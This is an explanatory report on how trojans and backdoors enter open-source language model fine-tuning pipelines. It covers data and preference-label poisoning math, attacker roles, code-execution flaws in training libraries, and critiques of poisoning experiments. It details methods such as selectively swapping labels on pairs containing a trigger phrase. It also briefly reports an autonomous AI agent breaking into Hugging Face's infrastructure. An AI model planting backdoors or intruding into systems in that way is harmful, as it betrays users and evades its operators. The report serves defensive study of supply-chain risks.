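# Trojans in open-source language model pipelines: supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback as the attack surface

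## How open language models are fine-tuned and where a trojan can enter

A trojan, or backdoor, in a language model is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs the model answers much as a clean one would, so ordinary use and testing give little sign of the backdoor. An attacker can plant one by tampering with the training data, the model's weights, or the training software. People who build on open models get most of these from others.

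A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. Most organisations cannot afford this stage, called pretraining, but the training that follows, called post-training, can be cheap. One method, 4-bit QLoRA, compresses a downloaded model's weights, freezes them and trains a small set of added ones. LLaMA-Factory's *Unified Efficient Fine-Tuning of 100+ LLMs*, the project page of a popular fine-tuning tool, estimates that a seven-billion-parameter model needs only 6 GB of graphics memory with this method. A gaming card has that much, so a lone developer can adapt a company's published checkpoint (a saved set of weights) at home.

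Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to reproduce given responses to given prompts. Training on preferences comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices to score any response, and the language model learns to write responses that score well.

### One project from download to release

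Suppose a developer at a small company builds a help desk assistant by following the example commands in the documentation of OpenRLHF, an open-source fine-tuning library. She downloads Llama 3 8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model, and OpenOrca, a public collection of questions and answers, then runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on up to 500,000 of the OpenOrca examples. Next she downloads a preference dataset, which gives a chosen and a rejected response for each prompt, and trains a reward model on it. For reinforcement learning, she needs a third dataset that contains only prompts. The fine-tuned model answers them, the reward model scores the answers, and the program adjusts the fine-tuned model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

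The command for reinforcement learning points to an SFT checkpoint and a reward model that the OpenRLHF project has published on the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models and datasets, rather than to the two models that the developer has just trained. Anyone who copies the commands line by line therefore ends up using three downloaded sets of weights and three downloaded datasets inside a container image (a packaged operating environment) from Nvidia. The developer made none of these, and they are too large for her to read through, though there is no reason to think that any of them is bad.

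She could also have skipped the reward model and reinforcement learning by using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the preference pairs. Or, if her task has answers that a program can check, she could replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, such as a test suite or an answer check. In OpenRLHF, she would write this reward as a short Python function. The function receives the reference answer from a field in the dataset, so whoever filled in that field also influences the reward.

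At the end she saves a new checkpoint. If she uploads it to the Hub, someone else can download it and use it as the starting point for their own project.

### The libraries

Five open-source libraries appear often in work of this kind. The fullest comparison of how widely they are used is in Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026). Hugging Face runs the Hub and maintains TRL, one of the five, and the post announces its own product, so its judgments of quality deserve some caution, but the counts are easy to check. The post omits Axolotl, but SourcePulse's *axolotl by axolotl-ai-cloud*, a page of repository statistics, gives a figure for it from May 2026.

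| Library | What it does | Monthly downloads from PyPI, March 2026 | GitHub stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | General post-training library with more than 75 methods | 3.0 million | 17,800 (March 2026) |
| LLaMA-Factory | Fine-tuning without writing code, from a command line or web page | 25,600 | 69,000 (March 2026) |
| Axolotl | Whole fine-tuning pipeline from one configuration file | no figure in the comparison | 11,647 (May 2026) |
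| OpenRLHF | Reinforcement learning spread over many graphics processors | 3,600 | 9,200 (March 2026) |
| verl | Large-scale reinforcement learning | 101,600 | 20,200 (March 2026) |

The download column counts downloads from PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install packages, including those by automated builds that reinstall a package every night. The star column counts bookmarks on GitHub. Neither measures the number of users. The columns rank the libraries very differently, probably in part because PyPI doesn't count people who follow LLaMA-Factory's instructions to copy the source code from GitHub or use a container image. LLaMA-Factory had 76,242 stars by 23 November 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects.

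Hugging Face's *TRL* documentation now lists proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm of classic RLHF, among its experimental trainers. The library's stable core covers SFT, DPO, reward modelling and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method described below. The order in which these methods arrived explains the split. PPO came first and made a learned reward model seem indispensable. DPO then worked without one, and GRPO brought reinforcement learning back for mathematics, code and tool use, where a program can often score the outputs.

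LLaMA-Factory lists Amazon and Nvidia among its users and lets people select from more than fifty instruction datasets by name. Axolotl, as described in *A Free and Open Source LLM Fine-tuning Framework*, runs data preparation, training, evaluation and inference from a single text file, and loads datasets from the Hub, a local disk or any of several cloud stores. OpenRLHF is built on Ray, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Hugging Face's Transformers, according to its paper, *OpenRLHF* (2024). The last of the five, verl, came from ByteDance's Seed team. It handles both learned and verifiable rewards for models of up to 671 billion parameters, and its adopters and contributors include Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI, Microsoft Research and LinkedIn.

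The five tools in the table are less independent than they appear. Axolotl builds on TRL, and LLaMA-Factory uses TRL for preference training and PPO. Hugging Face says that a renamed argument or a changed default in TRL used to become "someone else's incident" immediately. A malicious change to TRL would reach the projects that depend on it in the same way.

### What each training stage optimises

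A loss function is the quantity that training tries to minimize. Each loss below contains terms that come from outside, and those are the terms an attacker can reach. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first four losses in a common notation, which the formulas below follow with small changes. The language model is $\pi$, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it writes the response $y$ to the prompt $x$.

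For SFT the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{sft}}}\left[\log \pi(y\mid x)\right].$$

$\mathcal{D}_{\text{sft}}$ is the dataset of prompts and responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. The model generates one token at a time, so $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the response's tokens. The loss is close to zero for a response to which the model already assigns high probability and large for an unlikely one. Training lowers the loss by making the given responses more likely, whatever they contain. A poisoned example has the form $(\mathcal{T}(x), y_{\text{adv}})$, where $\mathcal{T}$ inserts the trigger into the prompt and $y_{\text{adv}}$ is the response the attacker wants. It enters the average like any clean example. If the trigger is unusual, no clean example pairs a triggered prompt with the right response.

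The reward model learns from pairs by the Bradley-Terry loss, which takes its name from a 1952 model of paired comparisons:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}}\left[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pref}}$ is the preference dataset, $y^+$ the chosen response, $y^-$ the rejected one, $r_\theta(x,y)$ the score from the reward model with weights $\theta$, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that turns any number into a probability. If the chosen response scores 2 and the rejected one 0, the predicted probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $\sigma(2)\approx 0.88$, and the loss is about 0.13. Swapping the two labels raises the loss to about 2.13, so training strongly adjusts the weights toward reversing the scores. Skimming the dataset for suspicious content would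 not reveal the swap, because it leaves both texts unchanged and noticing it requires judging the quality of both responses.

Reinforcement learning in classic RLHF then solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{X}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$\mathcal{X}$ is the set of prompts. The first term is the average score of the responses the model writes. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the reference model, which is normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over those same responses, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. OpenRLHF's example starts $\beta$ at 0.01. At that weight, a response that is 150 times as likely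 under the model as under the reference has a log ratio of about 5, which reduces its reward by 0.05 points. PPO is the algorithm that maximises this objective. It also limits how far any single update can move the model, separately from the KL penalty.

Under this objective, the language model learns from its own responses, so a poisoned reward model can reinforce only behaviour that the language model sometimes produces. The penalty measures distance from the model the developer started with. If that model had a backdoor, the penalty discourages unlearning it, just as it discourages any other change.

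DPO folds the reward model and the reinforcement learning into one loss. The language model's own probabilities supply a score for each response:

$$s(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

For a single preference pair the loss is then

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s(x,y^+)-s(x,y^-)\big),$$

and training lowers its average over the preference dataset. This is the Bradley-Terry loss with $s$ in the place of the reward model's score, so $\beta$ again governs how tightly the reference model holds. Training raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the reference. A swapped label acts on the language model directly here. In RLHF it has to corrupt the reward model first.

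GRPO samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and asks how each did compared with the rest. If their rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where std is the standard deviation. Training makes responses with a positive advantage likelier and the others less likely. Say the model answers a mathematics problem four times and only the first answer passes the check, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all four fail, every difference from the mean is zero and the prompt teaches nothing. (Hugging Face plans a warning in TRL for this case.) Some variants change the formula: OpenRLHF also offers Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the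 standard deviation. The rewards may come from a learned model or from a program, and with a program the outside parts are the prompts, the reference answers and the checking code.

### Triggers and how to count their effect

*A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) sorts triggers by level. The simplest triggers are a misspelling, a rare token or an inserted sentence. Others are changes of syntax, topic or style. For example, the trigger might be a whole prompt written in archaic English. Zhou and colleagues consider these stealthier because no single word looks out of place. A trigger can also be spread over several turns of a conversation, so that nobody who inspects one message at a time will see all of it.

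Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the model learns, and the poison rate is the share of a stated dataset that the attacker controls. Sanderson and colleagues build an SFT set of 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which teach the model to refuse harmful requests. They define their SFT poison rate as a share of those 4,500, so a rate of 2% is 90 examples. The same 90 examples are 0.37% of the whole SFT set and would be 0.018% of the help-desk developer's 500,000 examples. Comparing poison rates between papers therefore requires knowing the denominator, and the absolute number also helps if the paper gives it.

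The other measures come from testing the finished model. The numbers that follow are invented, to show the arithmetic.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model shows the behaviour the attacker intended. If a tester puts the trigger into 200 held-out harmful questions and the model complies with 150, the ASR is 75%.

The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger that still produce the same behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues measure nearly the same thing as "clean ASR", using harmful questions with no trigger. Other inputs, such as everyday prompts or prompts that resemble the trigger, can give quite different rates for the same model. ASR is hard to interpret without such a rate for comparison. If a model complies with 70% of harmful questions without the trigger and 75% with it, it behaves badly either way, and there is little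 evidence of a backdoor.

Survival is the ASR that remains after a later training stage that the attacker does not control. Suppose the developer now runs DPO on clean data, the tester repeats the 200 triggered questions, and the model complies with 30. Survival is 30 out of 200, or 15%. It would also be fair to say that 20% of the original effect remains, since the model complied with 150 questions before, but this report always calculates survival from the full set of triggered questions.

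Testers also have to decide which responses count as the attacker's behaviour. Sanderson and colleagues read the responses by hand and also compare the scores that a separate, clean reward model gives to triggered and untriggered responses. Small test sets limit what any such count can show. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, the true rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence. All of these tests except the false triggering rate also require the tester to know the trigger. A researcher who planted the backdoor knows it, but the help-desk developer doesn't, so she can't compute an ASR or a survival rate for her own model, however many prompts she tries.

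### A backdoor, a bias and malicious code

The help-desk assistant could go wrong in three ways that people tend to run together.

In the first case, the model has a triggered backdoor. Training on a poisoned dataset has made it drop its safety rules whenever a customer's message contains a certain odd phrase. The attacker knows the phrase and can use it to get responses without those rules, while customers who never write it get normal service.

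In the second case, the assistant has learned to disparage one competitor's products. This is a bias without a trigger, so any customer or tester who raises the subject will see it. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (Entezami and Naseh, 2025) describes an attack with this aim. In its scenario, a user wants to make a model less hateful, but the training platform undermines this by swapping labels on preference pairs that concern race, gender, religion and similar topics. The resulting model would have a weakness on those topics for every user. The distinction between such a bias and a backdoor isn't always clear, since the survey by Zhou and colleagues counts topics among the possible triggers. A workable rule is to call the behaviour a bias if ordinary users would encounter it in normal use, because a good behavioural test can then find it without any secret knowledge.

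The third way needn't involve the model. A package the developer installed contains code that copies her passwords and access keys to a stranger's server. The model's weights may be clean, and no test of the assistant's answers would reveal the theft. Ordinary software security provides the remedies, as it does for known vulnerabilities in the libraries.

Malicious code can, however, be a means to the other two, as in Entezami and Naseh's attack. Their platform contains a hidden classifier that searches the user's preference data for examples on the target topic. If it finds any, the platform swaps the labels of some or all of them before the reward model trains. The file the user uploaded doesn't change, so auditing their own copy would not reveal the attack.

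### Who can reach which part

According to Zhou and colleagues, attackers commonly upload poisoned examples to public datasets or publish model checkpoints that already contain a backdoor. A full pipeline has other entry points too. Sorting attackers by what they control is useful because a result for one kind of attacker often doesn't hold for another.

| Attacker | Controls | Parts within reach |
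|---|---|---|
| Data contributor | Some of the examples in a shared dataset | SFT prompts and responses; the texts in preference pairs; prompts and reference answers for reinforcement learning |
| Annotator | Judgements about texts that others supply | Preference labels, and through them the reward model or the DPO-trained model |
| Model supplier | A complete set of weights | The starting checkpoint; a downloaded reward model; a teacher model that writes training data |
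| Library or package maintainer | Code that runs during training | Data after loading; the loss; the reward function; the saved checkpoint; the developer's machine and credentials |
| Operator of the training machine | Hardware, storage and system software | Everything in the row above, plus files at rest before and after training |

The data contributor is in theory the weakest of these attackers and probably the easiest to become. The contributor only needs to upload a dataset that somebody uses, or add to a collection that others merge into theirs, but can't choose the training method, remove clean examples or see the finished dataset. Studies differ in how much control over the data they give the attacker. Sanderson and colleagues let the attacker replace part of a clean dataset with poisoned examples. Entezami and Naseh object that much of the earlier work on preference poisoning gives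 the adversary access to the entire preference dataset, an assumption they think may not hold in practice.

An annotator has more control over the judgements than over the text. Usually someone else picks the prompts and the model writes the responses, so an annotator who wants a trigger in the data must wait for one to appear or find a way to insert it. The attacker does not have to be a hired annotator. Entezami and Naseh cite 2024 work by Chen and colleagues in which the adversaries are ordinary users of a company's chatbot. The company collects preference data from its conversations, and the users put trigger words in their own prompts.

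The model supplier provides all the weights at once, and a single downloaded checkpoint can fill several roles. In OpenRLHF's example, the same ready-made SFT model is the starting point for both the reward model and the reinforcement learning, where a frozen copy normally serves as the reference. A supplier's model can also influence training less visibly, through its outputs. Several of the instruction datasets that LLaMA-Factory offers have names that mark them as the output of other models, such as "Alpaca GPT4" and "Chinese-DeepSeek-R1-Distill". The current release of TRL also includes a stable trainer for distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's full distribution over next tokens, so the teacher's supplier is in effect a data contributor who writes the entire dataset.

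A library's maintainer could tamper with the data, the weights or the code, because the library's code handles all of them. The developer mostly has to trust the maintainer. PyPI warns on its package pages that it distributes packages and does not audit them. Some releases carry a signed record of where they were built. The files of Axolotl 0.21.1 have one, while those of verl 0.9.1 do not. Because such a record ties a file to its publisher, it would expose a file swapped by a stranger, but it would not protect against a maintainer who had turned hostile or lost control of the project's account. The maintainers of the packages these libraries depend on, such as Ray or DeepSpeed, can do the same damage.

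The developer's employer, a cloud company or a seller of cheap rented hardware may operate the training machine. A malicious operator can insert a trojan by editing the saved weights after training ends, even if the training data was clean. OpenRLHF can also send responses to a remote reward server and use the scores it returns, so the operator of that server controls the reward without needing access to the developer's systems.

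Sanderson and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, a single adversary poisons several stages with the same trigger. In the second, each stage has a separate adversary with a different trigger and goal, and none of them knows the others' data or budgets. A developer who takes her instruction data, preference labels and starting weights from three strangers could face either case.

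## Flaws and tampering in the training software

In June 2025 GitHub published an advisory about how LLaMA-Factory loaded reward models. A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer, the value head, which turns the network's internal state into a score. LLaMA-Factory read that layer from a separate file. According to *CVE-2025-53002 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), it loaded the file without a safety setting. A malicious file could therefore run any command on the developer's machine without her noticing. Version 0.9.4 fixed the flaw.

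PyTorch model files use pickle, Python's standard way of saving objects. A pickle file is a series of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call functions, so loading a model file can run commands. PyTorch's loading function has an option that restricts a file to plain numbers and a few harmless types, but LLaMA-Factory had left it off for the value head.

Model publishers can also distribute code openly. Hugging Face's Transformers library may not support a model with an unusual architecture, so the publisher puts Python files in the repository beside the weights. Transformers downloads and runs those files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code` to true. The option lets people use these models, but turning it on means running a stranger's code.

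### Advisories for the five libraries

Through version 0.9.5, LLaMA-Factory's web interface always loaded models with the trust option on, without letting users choose, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53876* (2026). Anyone who could reach the page could therefore make the server run code from a model of their choosing. The official record of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2026-58116* (2026), includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 30 June 2026. CISA rated exploitation as "proof of concept", meaning that a public demonstration existed but CISA knew of no real attack. In mid-November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-58116* still listed no fixed version. Until one appears, OffSeq recommends giving only trusted people access to the web interface and loading only trusted models.

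Axolotl did have a check, but the trust option defaulted to `None`, Python's value for "nothing chosen", instead of `False`. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-86169* (2026), the check let `None` through, and a later step loaded the base model with trust switched on. That step belongs to multipack, which packs several short training examples into one sequence to save computing time. A user who had never set the option could therefore run a stranger's code just by naming the stranger's model as the base model. VulnCheck's *Axolotl through 0.18.0 Remote Code Execution via Multipack Patching* credits Gregory Tan with finding the flaw, which Axolotl 0.19.0 fixed.

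The older of verl's two advisories concerns a script that merges the pieces of a checkpoint after training on several processors. The script loaded those pieces with the same PyTorch option off. *CVE-2025-50461* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the affected version as 3.0.0. That must be a mistake, since verl's releases in 2026 still had numbers below 1. Snyk's *Deserialization of Untrusted Data Affecting verl package, versions [,0.4.0)* (2025) gives a more believable range, everything before 0.4.0.

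The newer verl flaw is in a verifiable reward, where a function that checks whether two mathematical answers are equal passed text to `eval`, which runs text as Python code. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) describes the flaw as difficult to exploit and reports that ByteDance did not respond to the person who reported it. The text in such a comparison normally comes from the dataset's reference answers and the language model's output, so the untrusted input is presumably something a developer would think of as data to be graded. Snyk's *verl@0.9.0* still listed that release as vulnerable.

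TRL and OpenRLHF appear to have no official advisories of their own. In April 2026, the third-party scanner DepScope listed no known vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's TRL 1.2.0. Another scanner, Spectra Assure, found no sign of tampering or malware in a recent TRL release. Safety, a commercial vulnerability database, listed no vulnerabilities in OpenRLHF up to version 0.5.3, which dates from December 2024.

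These clean results cover only the libraries' own code. TRL builds on Transformers, as Socket's package page notes, and so does OpenRLHF. In 2026 researchers disclosed that a model's configuration file could make Transformers download and run code from another repository. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* reports that this worked even when the user had set `trust_remote_code` to false, as Hugging Face recommends. According to Corgea's *HuggingFace transformers vulnerable to remote code execution*, every version before 5.3.0 had the flaw. SC Media limits it to versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x on machines with the `kernels` package installed, and estimates that those versions were downloaded 232 million times in the six months before the fix. The narrower range is probably right, because a flaw in every earlier version would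 have been open for years.

A second Transformers flaw affected people who resumed an interrupted run. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-1839*, the library's trainer unsafely loaded the checkpoint file that stores the random number generator's state. The flaw mainly affects PyTorch versions before 2.6, because 2.6 made safe loading the default.

| Flaw | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity out of 10 | Record |
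|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Factory, value head file | up to 0.9.3 | 0.9.4 | no score from NIST | NVD |
| LLaMA-Factory, trust always on | up to 0.9.5 | none listed in November 2026 | 9.8 | Positive Technologies |
| Axolotl, default past the check | before 0.19.0 | 0.19.0 | 8.7 | OSV |
| verl, checkpoint merging | before 0.4.0 | 0.4.0 | 6.5 | Snyk, INCIBE |
| verl, answer checker | up to 0.7.1 at first report; 0.9.0 still listed | none listed | 5.6 | GitLab, Snyk |
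| Transformers, configuration file | before 5.3.0 | 5.3.0 | 7.8 | Corgea |

The scores come from different versions of the same scale, so small gaps between them mean little. OSV's *GHSA-h57c-v2v3-5v3v* (2026) gives the verl answer checker 5.6 on one version and 2.9 on another.

The same mistakes appear in related projects. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2522* (2026) describes a training script in InstructLab, another fine-tuning tool, that always trusted model code. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-25873* (2026) reports that the reward server in OmniGen2-RL, reinforcement learning software for an image model, let any outsider who could reach it run commands.

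### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors, a file format that Hugging Face introduced in 2022, solves the pickle problem for weights. A safetensors file first lists the name, number type, shape and position of each array it holds, and the rest is raw numbers. It contains no instructions, so a program that loads it has nothing to execute. LLaMA-Factory's value head flaw could not have occurred if the library had accepted only this format.

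Most of the other flaws would have remained even with safetensors, because the code came from a Python file in the repository, a configuration file, or the text of an answer. A developer who accepts only safetensors files still has to keep `trust_remote_code` off and update Transformers.

The format also does not affect what the weights make the model do. If an attacker fine-tunes a model on poisoned data, the saved file has the same arrays with the same shapes as the original and differs only in their values, as it would after honest fine-tuning. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) notes that a model can be safe to load and still malicious to run. A format check cannot find this kind of trojan, though comparing the weights with a declared original can show that something changed.

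### Trusted packages that turned hostile

The advisories so far describe unintentional mistakes that an attacker could exploit. But on 17 November 2026, somebody published two malicious releases of agent-framework, Microsoft's official Python toolkit for building AI agents. It isn't a training library, but developers install it from PyPI just as they install TRL or Axolotl, and the attack would have worked equally well with either.

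Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* draws on analyses by the security companies StepSecurity, OX Security and Socket. The code added to the framework ran whenever Python started, even if no program used the framework. It collected passwords and access keys, including saved credentials for Hugging Face, Git, Docker and Microsoft's cloud, and sent them to the attacker. It also searched the settings of up to 300 other running programs and requested new access tokens from cloud services, though StepSecurity found no confirmation that any service issued them. The framework still worked as usual because the malicious releases loaded Microsoft's genuine core package.

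After PyPI blocked the first bad release, 1.26.1, the attacker uploaded 1.26.2, which PyPI also blocked. The attacker could evidently still publish under Microsoft's name, and none of the three companies explained how. According to OX, the package normally gets 192,534 downloads a month, but nobody has said how many people installed the two bad versions.

Something similar had happened to a real training library in April. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) reproduces a notice from the developers of PyTorch Lightning, which many people use to organise training code. In it, the developers reported that some releases on PyPI contained malicious code that seemed to harvest credentials. Mondoo (2026) lists versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 as affected and tells developers to delete them. In late April the PyTorch Lightning developers were still investigating the cause.

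Developers who pinned exact versions and waited before taking new ones would probably have avoided both packages. Eric Paulsen of the software company Coder, quoted by Help Net Security, also recommends installing from an internal store of approved packages and running each build on a machine that is deleted afterwards. He would give those machines short-lived credentials and let them connect only to approved addresses. These measures don't require anyone to spot the malicious code in time.

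### From stolen credentials to altered models

Researchers and companies have shown that attackers can run code on training machines and steal credentials. Either could lead to a trojan. An attacker who runs code on a training machine can tamper with as much as a library's maintainer can, and one who steals a Hugging Face key with write permission could replace a checkpoint that thousands of people download. No public account of the flaws and incidents above reports that anyone used them to plant a trojan.

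GCVE's *GHSA-xj56-p8mm-qmxj* (2025), a copy of the GitHub advisory on the value head flaw, lists "persistent backdoors in the system" among the possible consequences. "Backdoors" here means malware that gives an attacker lasting access to the computer, rather than anything in the model's behaviour.

The incident with the most potential for such tampering took place at Hugging Face. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's infrastructure through a malicious dataset in the data-processing pipeline (Mitchell, 2026, *Hugging Face hit by AI agent intrusion in production*). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to some internal datasets and service credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces (small applications hosted on the site). Mitchell adds that the company verified that its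 published packages and container images were clean.

Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of unauthorised packages doesn't show that the intruder lacked the access to ship one. That seems right, and the same caution applies to the other incidents. Security companies found the malicious agent-framework releases by examining code that any expert would recognise as hostile. Swapped preference labels or slightly altered weights look like ordinary training material, and a company that had just lost its passwords might not think to look for them. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence that attackers rarely tamper with labels or weights, but it would be stronger if people routinely checked.

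### A training platform that swaps labels

In an experiment, Entezami and Naseh built the label-swapping platform described in the previous section and tested it against a user who wants to reduce hate speech. They trained a copy of DistilBERT, a small language model, as the platform's hidden classifier.

For the user's data, Entezami and Naseh took 6,192 preference pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. The classifier had flagged 1,548 of these as hate speech, and the other 4,644 were selected at random. The platform then swapped the labels of 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the flagged pairs. Entezami and Naseh trained two reward models on each version, one from DistilBERT and one from the smallest GPT-2, and measured how often each model preferred the right response on HH-RLHF's test set, where guessing would score 50%.

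| Share of flagged pairs swapped | Pairs swapped | Share of whole dataset | Accuracy, DistilBERT | Accuracy, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 0 | 0% | 65.74% | 66.65% |
| 25% | 387 | 6.25% | 63.66% | 65.61% |
| 50% | 774 | 12.5% | 62.67% | 66.00% |
| 75% | 1,161 | 18.75% | 59.90% | 63.01% |
| 100% | 1,548 | 25% | 59.08% | 63.36% |

DistilBERT loses 6.7 points and GPT-2 loses 3.3 when every flagged label is swapped. A user who saw only the final figure might attribute it to a small dataset, especially since the clean models are not very accurate either. Accuracy doesn't fall steadily as more labels are swapped: GPT-2 does slightly better at 50% than at 25%, and better at 100% than at 75%. Entezami and Naseh report one figure per setting without repeated runs, so differences of less than a point are probably noise.

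These are averages over the whole test set, which can hide a large change on one topic. For example, if a reward model were right on 66% of pairs whatever the topic, and a tenth of the test pairs involved hate speech, an attack that completely reversed its judgement on those pairs would cut its accuracy on them to 34%, but its overall accuracy only to 62.8%. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the targeted pairs alone, which would have measured the attack much better.

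Entezami and Naseh also looked for the effect on the topic by giving the reward models 1,284 texts related to hate speech and plotting the scores. The poisoned models generally gave higher scores than the clean ones, so they infer that the poisoned models encourage such content. This inference is shaky because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, and adding 5 to every score would not change it. Reward models from separate training runs therefore have no common zero, and one can score every text higher than another does while ranking the texts the same way.

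The last part of the experiment covers the whole pipeline. Entezami and Naseh used PPO to train three GPT-2 models, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, against each reward model. The 30,328 training prompts came mostly from a collection of toxic text openings, with 3,000 lines of everyday dialogue for variety. Each trained model then answered the 1,284 evaluation prompts, and the clean reward model scored the answers. Because the same reward model scored every answer, these scores share a common zero and can be compared directly.

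Models trained against a poisoned reward model tended to score lower, most clearly when the platform had swapped every flagged label. Entezami and Naseh report a significant change even when it had swapped only 25% of them. The largest model's scores instead clustered near zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign of lower-quality answers. Training against GPT-2 reward models shifted scores in a similar way.

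All of this evidence consists of plotted score distributions. Without a count of hateful answers before and after the attack, we can't tell how much more hateful the models became. The choice of judge also favours the clean models, because they were trained against that same reward model and the others were trained against a different one. Some gap would probably appear even if the second reward model were also clean and simply came from another training run. A comparison with a second clean reward model would have settled this. Entezami and Naseh acknowledge that a reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human preferences and that a large human evaluation would be more reliable.

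The experiment also has no trigger, so the result is a bias rather than a backdoor. Entezami and Naseh wrote the hostile platform themselves, and nothing suggests that TRL, OpenRLHF or any other real library contains anything like it. The accuracy figures do show that swapping labels inside the training software can damage a reward model. It remains unclear how much this damage would affect a modern language model, since all the models had fewer than a billion parameters.

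### How many swapped labels reverse a preference

Some simple mathematics predicts when swapped labels weaken a preference and when they reverse it. Take a group of similar preference pairs about which people agree completely: the polite response is always better than the hateful one. An attacker swaps the labels on a share $f$ of them at random, so the reward model can't tell which pairs are wrong. Let $m$ be the margin, meaning the score of the polite response minus the score of the hateful one. The average Bradley-Terry loss over the group is

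$$L(m) = -(1-f)\log\sigma(m) - f\log\sigma(-m).$$

The first term comes from the honest labels and pushes the margin up. The second comes from the swapped labels and pushes it down. To find where they balance, take the derivative:

$$L'(m) = -(1-f)\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) + f\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(m) - (1-f).$$

This is zero when $\sigma(m) = 1-f$, which gives

$$m = \log\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

With a quarter of the labels swapped, the margin settles at $\log 3 \approx 1.10$. The reward model still prefers the polite response and assigns a 75% probability to a person agreeing, which matches the share of unswapped labels. With half swapped, the margin is 0 and the model has no preference. With three quarters swapped, the margin is −1.10, and the model prefers the hateful response as strongly as it preferred the polite one at 25%. With none or all of the labels swapped, the margin has no finite limit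 and keeps moving in one direction until training stops.

Real annotators disagree. If 30% of the labels in a group favour the worse response, the clean margin is $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$. Swapping a random quarter of the labels raises that share to 40% and cuts the margin to about 0.41. Whatever the initial level of disagreement, the margin still changes sign when the swapped share passes one half, as long as a majority originally favoured the better response.

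Entezami and Naseh's attack rates are shares of the flagged pairs, so each corresponds to $f$, provided that the reward model learned to recognise the topic. The formula then predicts that the preference changes sign between 50% and 75%. Both reward models also lose more accuracy between these two settings than between any other adjacent pair, 2.8 points for DistilBERT and 3.0 for GPT-2. This fits the prediction, but with single runs it could be chance. The formula also makes the claimed effect at 25% harder to interpret, because at that rate the reward model should still push the language model away from hate speech, only less strongly. A lower score may therefore reflect weaker training in the right direction.

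The effect of swapped labels depends on their share within a group of pairs that the reward model can tell apart from the rest, and that group may be tiny. For example, a dataset might have 10,000 pairs, of which 100 contain a particular unusual phrase. If an attacker swaps 100 labels at random across the dataset, $f$ is 1% everywhere and the margin settles at $\log 99 \approx 4.60$, which is still a strong preference for the better response. If the attacker instead swaps the labels of the 100 pairs with the phrase, the poison rate for the whole dataset is still 1%, but $f$ is 100% within that group. The reward model can then learn to treat the phrase as a trigger, reversing its preference when the phrase appears and leaving it unchanged otherwise.

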